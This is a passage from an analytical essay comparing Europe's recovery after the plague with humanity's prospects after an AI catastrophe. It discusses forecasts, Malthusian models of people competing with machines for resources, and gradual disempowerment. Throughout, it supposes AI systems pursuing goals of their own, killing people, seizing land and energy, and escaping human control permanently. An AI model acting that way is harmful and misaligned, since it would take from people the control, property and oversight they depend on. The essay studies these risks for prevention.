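In most of Growiec and Prettner's other scenarios, an AI that controls the economy keeps working but pursues the wrong goals. It might place no value on human consumption and use energy and materials for something else. It might value most of what people need but leave out something vital, such as fresh water. Or it might value something that turns out to be lethal to people. In all three cases everyone dies, at once or later, leaving no survivors whose recovery the plague could help predict.

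Growiec and Prettner's model tracks only whether humanity survives, so it has no outcome in which 40 per cent of people die and the rest start again. They also discuss permanent disempowerment, in which houses and farms might be undamaged, the economy might grow and the population might not fall. Records of deaths and ruined buildings would then show no catastrophe.

But people would have lost control over land, machines and laws, and that control seems to have determined who gained from the plague in England and Egypt. Whether people could regain control would depend largely on whether the AI stayed active.

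### Severity, duration and recoverability

A single scale of damage cannot capture these differences. Sienicki and Sienicki treat three questions separately: how much a catastrophe destroys, how long the effects last, and whether survivors could ever restore what they had lost. The plague and the Hiroshima bomb killed similar shares of the populations they struck, but Europe took far longer than Hiroshima to recover. Recovery is possible even after a very long collapse. Egypt had not yet recovered from the first plague pandemic in the year 800, but it later did.

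Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims an AI catastrophe would be final must explain why surviving societies could never reorganise and rebuild, not just describe enormous damage. This is a reasonable demand, and few catastrophe scenarios meet it. But Sienicki and Sienicki add that past recoveries do not guarantee future ones. People who expect survivors to recover also have to explain how they would do so after the particular catastrophe. For example, Europe's recovery after 1348 does not show how people would restart factories that only an AI could run.

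Sienicki and Sienicki also set out how recoverability enters the total risk:

existential risk = P × (1 − Q) + R

P is the probability that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the probability that, if this happens, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. R is the probability of reaching one of those three outcomes without such a catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over decisions to AI and cannot take them back. If P were 10 per cent, Q 80 per cent and R 1 per cent, the total probability of those outcomes would be 3 per cent. Europe's recovery from the plague is at most evidence about Q, and only for catastrophes that resemble the plague. It has no bearing on R, because gradual disempowerment can happen without any deaths.

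Q is easy to overestimate because it is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, an 85 per cent chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. If the outcomes are independent, Q is the product of these probabilities, about 73 per cent. If no two outcomes can occur together, Q is 70 per cent. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 85 per cent.

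Q can also fall when safety improves. Suppose that the chance of a recoverable catastrophe is 8 per cent and the chance of a permanent one is 2 per cent, so that Q is 80 per cent. A policy that cut these chances to 2 per cent and 1 per cent would halve the risk of a permanent loss, yet Q would fall to 67 per cent.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

Forecasters have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe separately from the chance that AI causes extinction, and the difference is roughly the chance they give to a catastrophe with survivors. The best-known figures come from the 2022 tournament reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event in which at least 10 per cent of the world's population died within five years, as one of them explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger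 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They treated a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as equivalent to extinction.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 18% | 25% |

On these figures, people would survive about three quarters or more of AI catastrophes. This is a rough guide, because dividing one median by another does not give any particular forecaster's view. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI one, but their figures imply that only one or two nuclear catastrophes in a hundred would leave no survivors, compared with almost one in five AI catastrophes.

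The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The figure is 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030.

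The tournament's short-range questions do not show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups disagree much more about extinction than about deaths. For biological risks, Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply 20 times the annual mortality that the superforecasters' do, but 140 times the annual risk of extinction.

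Forecasts on the website Metaculus also suggest that AI catastrophes would leave fewer survivors than pandemics. Its users estimated the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would reduce the human population by 95 per cent or more. At one point they gave 65 per cent for an AI catastrophe and 8 per cent for a biological one, but at another the AI figure in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) was 30 per cent. Because the AI estimate varied so much, it deserves little weight. A 95 per cent loss would also leave about 400 million people alive, so it would not mean extinction.

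Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In a June 2026 study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to become catastrophic within five years. Their definition included any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about 0.01 per cent of humanity, so nearly everyone would survive many of these catastrophes.

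Few forecasts address recoverability directly. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Its definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. A collapse that lasted 900,000 years would not count, so the estimates are very little help in judging whether survivors would recover on any timescale that mattered to them.

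Tournament forecasters who thought extinction unlikely often pointed to people in remote places. Millions live far from any city, and an AI competing with humanity for power or resources would have little reason to make the great effort needed to find them all. This is a good argument that some people would survive. But those survivors would be far from most of the world's machines, libraries and engineers, so they would be badly placed to rebuild an industrial society.

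## When the AI outlasts the catastrophe

When a tenant died in 1348, the land passed to an heir or went back to the lord, who then had to find someone else to farm it. Either way, a survivor usually ended up with it. The bacterium that causes plague lives in fleas, rats and people, so it did not compete with the survivors for land.

An AI system that had killed many people while pursuing some goal of its own might still be running afterwards. It would need electricity and computer chips and, if it kept expanding, land for power stations and metal for machines. The farms, mines and power lines that the dead left behind might then go to the AI instead of the survivors.

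### A race between people and machines

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, describe a Malthusian economy with two populations, people and AI systems that act for themselves. Both produce goods and use them to make more of their own kind. Producing a new human worker takes food, housing and about twenty years, while running another copy of an AI takes energy, silicon and aluminium. Human biology has barely changed, while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, and machines are also becoming more productive. People therefore fall behind in both productivity and population growth, and eventually lose the competition for scarce resources unless something intervenes. Growiec and Prettner add that software costs almost nothing to copy and can run on all the hardware available, whereas nobody can copy one person's abilities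 into another person's brain.

If machines doubled in number every year, they would multiply about 1,000-fold in ten years. A human population growing by 2 per cent a year, about as fast as the world's population has ever grown, would increase by 22 per cent in the same time.

Suppose a disaster kills 40 people out of 100 and spares the land, as the plague did, but leaves one machine that can do a person's work. In the simple Malthusian model, with land earning half of output and each machine counting as one more worker, the survivors' wages start about 28 per cent above their old level. Within five years the machines have replaced the lost workers and wages are back to their old level, a fall that took nearly three centuries in England after the plague. After ten years wages are 70 per cent below their old level, even though total output is more than three times what it was before the disaster.

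Doubling every year is a deliberately fast assumption. Growiec and Prettner expect growth in a fully automated economy to approach the historical pace of Moore's Law, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. At those rates, the number of machines grows 6-fold to 14-fold in ten years, and the survivors' wage gain lasts 12 to 16 years. Without machines, a human population growing at 2 per cent a year would erase the gain in about 26 years, so slower machines make less difference at first. But human population growth slows as wages fall, while machines can keep multiplying at wages too low for people to raise families.

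The long-run outcome depends on whether machines or people can keep growing in number on fewer resources. If a machine costs less to build and run than a person costs to feed and house, the number of machines rises until wages are too low for people to replace themselves. If wages settled at half the level that keeps the human population steady, then with the weaker feedback from the earlier worked example, the population would shrink by 0.5 per cent a year and halve in about 140 years. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that this could happen without anyone starving. It is enough that more and more people decide they can't afford housing and education for two children.

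### Why the number of people would stop mattering

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with a standard growth model. In this model computers at first do only a few jobs. They make the remaining human work more valuable, and wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, they replace people and wages fall. Output grows at this rate:

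output growth = (g + h × n + c × d) / (1 − k − c)

Here g is the growth of general technology, n is the growth of the human population and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters measure how much output depends on human labour (h), computers (c) and all other capital (k). Hanson sets g at 1 per cent and n at 1.5 per cent, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 per cent. With h = 0.25, c = 0.02 and k = 0.5, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year.

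When machines can do every job, the weight on human labour shifts to computers, so h becomes 0 and c becomes 0.27. Economic growth rises to 45 per cent a year, and human population growth no longer affects it. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years.

After 1348 western Europe was short of farm workers, and lords with empty farms had to offer better terms. In Hanson's model of a machine economy, growth would be the same whether the human population was rising or falling. But Hanson assumes that machines are available as soon as someone pays for them and never wear out, and these assumptions are least believable just after a catastrophe.

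### What would break the model

Low wages don't necessarily mean poverty, because wages are only one source of income. In the invented example, half of all output goes to whoever owns the land. The table shows average income per survivor after ten years of yearly doubling, with income per person before the disaster set at 100.

| Who owns the land and the machines | Income per survivor |
|---|---|
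| People own both | About 450 |
| People own the land, and the machines keep what they earn | About 240 |
| People own neither | About 15 |

Hanson also finds that people could get richer quickly if they kept a fixed share of all capital. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post that restates Hanson's later view, predicts that people will live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running.

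So much depends on whether people could keep their property. Korinek and Stiglitz think they might if AI were only slightly more intelligent than people, because property has not always belonged to the cleverest, and people could threaten to switch off the computers. If the gap were very large, they compare people to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite the less extreme precedent of England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs.

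Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the law could help by banning people from selling land and other scarce resources to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Without a ban, people would be tempted to sell, since AI systems could outbid any human buyer if they were more patient and earned more from the same resources. Energy is harder to protect because it gets used up, so people would need permanent rights to a supply, or an income that rose with its price. These measures would work only if the AI systems obeyed the law. After a mass death, many owners would also be dead and their heirs missing. Manor courts kept recording heirs through the plague, but a modern land registry might be offline.

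The race would also stop if machines still depended on human industry. An AI cannot double its numbers every year if people make its chips, and a catastrophe would break the long chains of specialists that chip factories need. An AI that killed a large share of humanity before robots could do that work would cut off its own supply of hardware. It might keep running on its existing machines, but they would wear out. Survivors would then face something more like a dangerous opponent running out of supplies than a growing population.

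Abundance could remove the competition. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if people and machines can make more of everything that production needs, wages need not fall, although labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending partly on how important natural resources are. An AI might make energy cheap, since the Earth receives far more energy from the sun than people use, but it could not make more land where people want to live. Hanson also considers the possibility that people might go on preferring human waiters or nurses. If only a fifth of the original weight on human labour survived in such jobs, and stayed constant, wages would rise with output again.

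### Losing control without losing anyone

None of this requires a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI setting out to take it. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its army for the same reason. Each choice is sensible in itself. But economies and states have served ordinary people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 per cent of US output goes to labour, and a government that depends on taxing that income has reason to keep its people educated and reasonably content. States funded by oil have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI companies to behave similarly.

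They describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or state payments, but have less and less say over what the economy makes or what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even as the economy grows fast. This is the same situation as in the two-population model, but it comes about without a disaster.

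Economic historians judge Europe's recovery by population, wages and GDP per head. In a case of relative disempowerment, population might hold steady and GDP per head would soar. Falling wages would be a warning, but generous state payments could make them seem unimportant. Studies of the plague don't need to measure who makes decisions, because a disease can't make them. For AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and whether elections still change policy.

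Sienicki and Sienicki similarly write that a large, healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while survivors of enormous mortality might still have a route to recovery. They do not count delegation itself as a loss, because people often hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, replace whoever is deciding or take the decision back. They consider the loss of that power existential only if it is permanent.

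Some obvious remedies would protect people's income but reduce their influence. If AI does most of the work, a government can tax its owners and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, but it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by relying more on a state that is itself under pressure to ignore its citizens. They also propose requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and making democratic institutions faster. They expect limits on AI influence to be mainly stopgaps, because countries that gave up some growth to keep people in charge would fall behind those that did not.

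### Whether people could take control back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat society as a passive audience. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but almost all of them make the problem worse. Historically, people have organised against technologies whose effects they disliked. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America included limits on AI among its demands. Workers displaced by AI may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were, because many are highly skilled. Jedlička also thinks Europe, China and the United States are more likely to follow separate paths than to drift together into one global loss of control.

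This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment would be smooth or uniform, but it is weaker evidence that people would win. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of their revolt were mostly short-lived. Their best leverage was that mill owners still needed workers, and automation would remove that need. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since we only know of the technological traps that societies escaped, and accepts that people could lose control permanently to a cognitively superior AI.

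Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones. If so, regaining control would be harder fifty years after a takeover than five years after. But this depends on AI capabilities continuing to grow. An AI that ran short of chips or power, or that was fighting another AI, might become easier to challenge. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

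Waiting helped medieval Europeans, which is the important difference between the plague and losing control to an AI. Plague became less destructive over the generations, and the survivors' descendants did not have to defeat it. The descendants of people who had lost control to an AI would probably have to act, and might have fewer means of doing so each year.

### If survivors rebuild the AI

If the AI instead failed or people shut it down, the survivors would be in a much better position, because it would no longer compete with them for land. But the danger might not be over. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that preparation can keep recovery possible, but that the threat can return if people lift emergency measures before eliminating it.

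Even if no copy of the AI survived, people could build another. Plague kept coming back for centuries without anyone wanting it to, but someone would have to make a new AI, which ought to make a repeat easier to prevent. Yet the survivors would have strong reasons to build one. After 1348 scarce labour raised wages, and in a modern economy it would also raise the reward for replacing workers with machines. The government of a country that had lost 40 per cent of its engineers and doctors would badly want software that could do their jobs, and might also fear that a rival was already building it.

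How soon they could succeed depends on the damage. If chip factories and data centres survived, the risk could return within a few years, while the population was still far below its old level. After a deep collapse it might take centuries, because survivors would first have to rebuild the industries that make chips. By then most of the details of how engineers had tried to make AI safe might be lost, because they are held mainly in digital files, which would not last long without maintenance, and in the memories of a small number of specialists.

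Matt Putz, in an online discussion of this risk, is more hopeful. He thinks a society close to building powerful AI would work hard to recover old knowledge, and might manage to read damaged hard drives. Even if it could not, it would know from early on that an earlier civilisation had built such an AI and what had followed, which could make governments far more careful. This seems right, but every ambitious government would also know that such an AI was possible, and copying an invention is easier than making it the first time.

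Encouragingly, medieval cities learned from the plague. Ragusa's quarantine gave some protection even though nobody knew what caused the disease. Survivors of an AI catastrophe might likewise agree on crude limits, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, without knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reasons to doubt that people would learn from smaller AI accidents. Engineers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can analyse in detail what failed inside. That would make the design hard to repair, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that people could learn simply not to build such systems. The larger problem with the comparison is that Ragusa could watch plague strike many cities many times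 before choosing a response. An AI catastrophe might offer only one lesson, and people would have to pass it on to descendants who could see the benefits of AI but had never seen the danger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt to build very powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending in permanent loss, a 30 per cent chance of causing a collapse from which people recover and try again, and a 60 per cent chance of leading to lasting safety. If the odds never change, the total chance of permanent loss is 10/(10 + 60), or about 14 per cent.

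If survivors learned enough to halve the chances of both permanent loss and collapse in every later attempt, the total would fall to about 12 per cent. If they forgot how to make AI safe, and the chance of permanent loss doubled in later attempts while the chance of collapse stayed the same, the total would rise to about 19 per cent. Even if they learned to avoid both dangers completely, the 10 per cent from the first attempt would remain.
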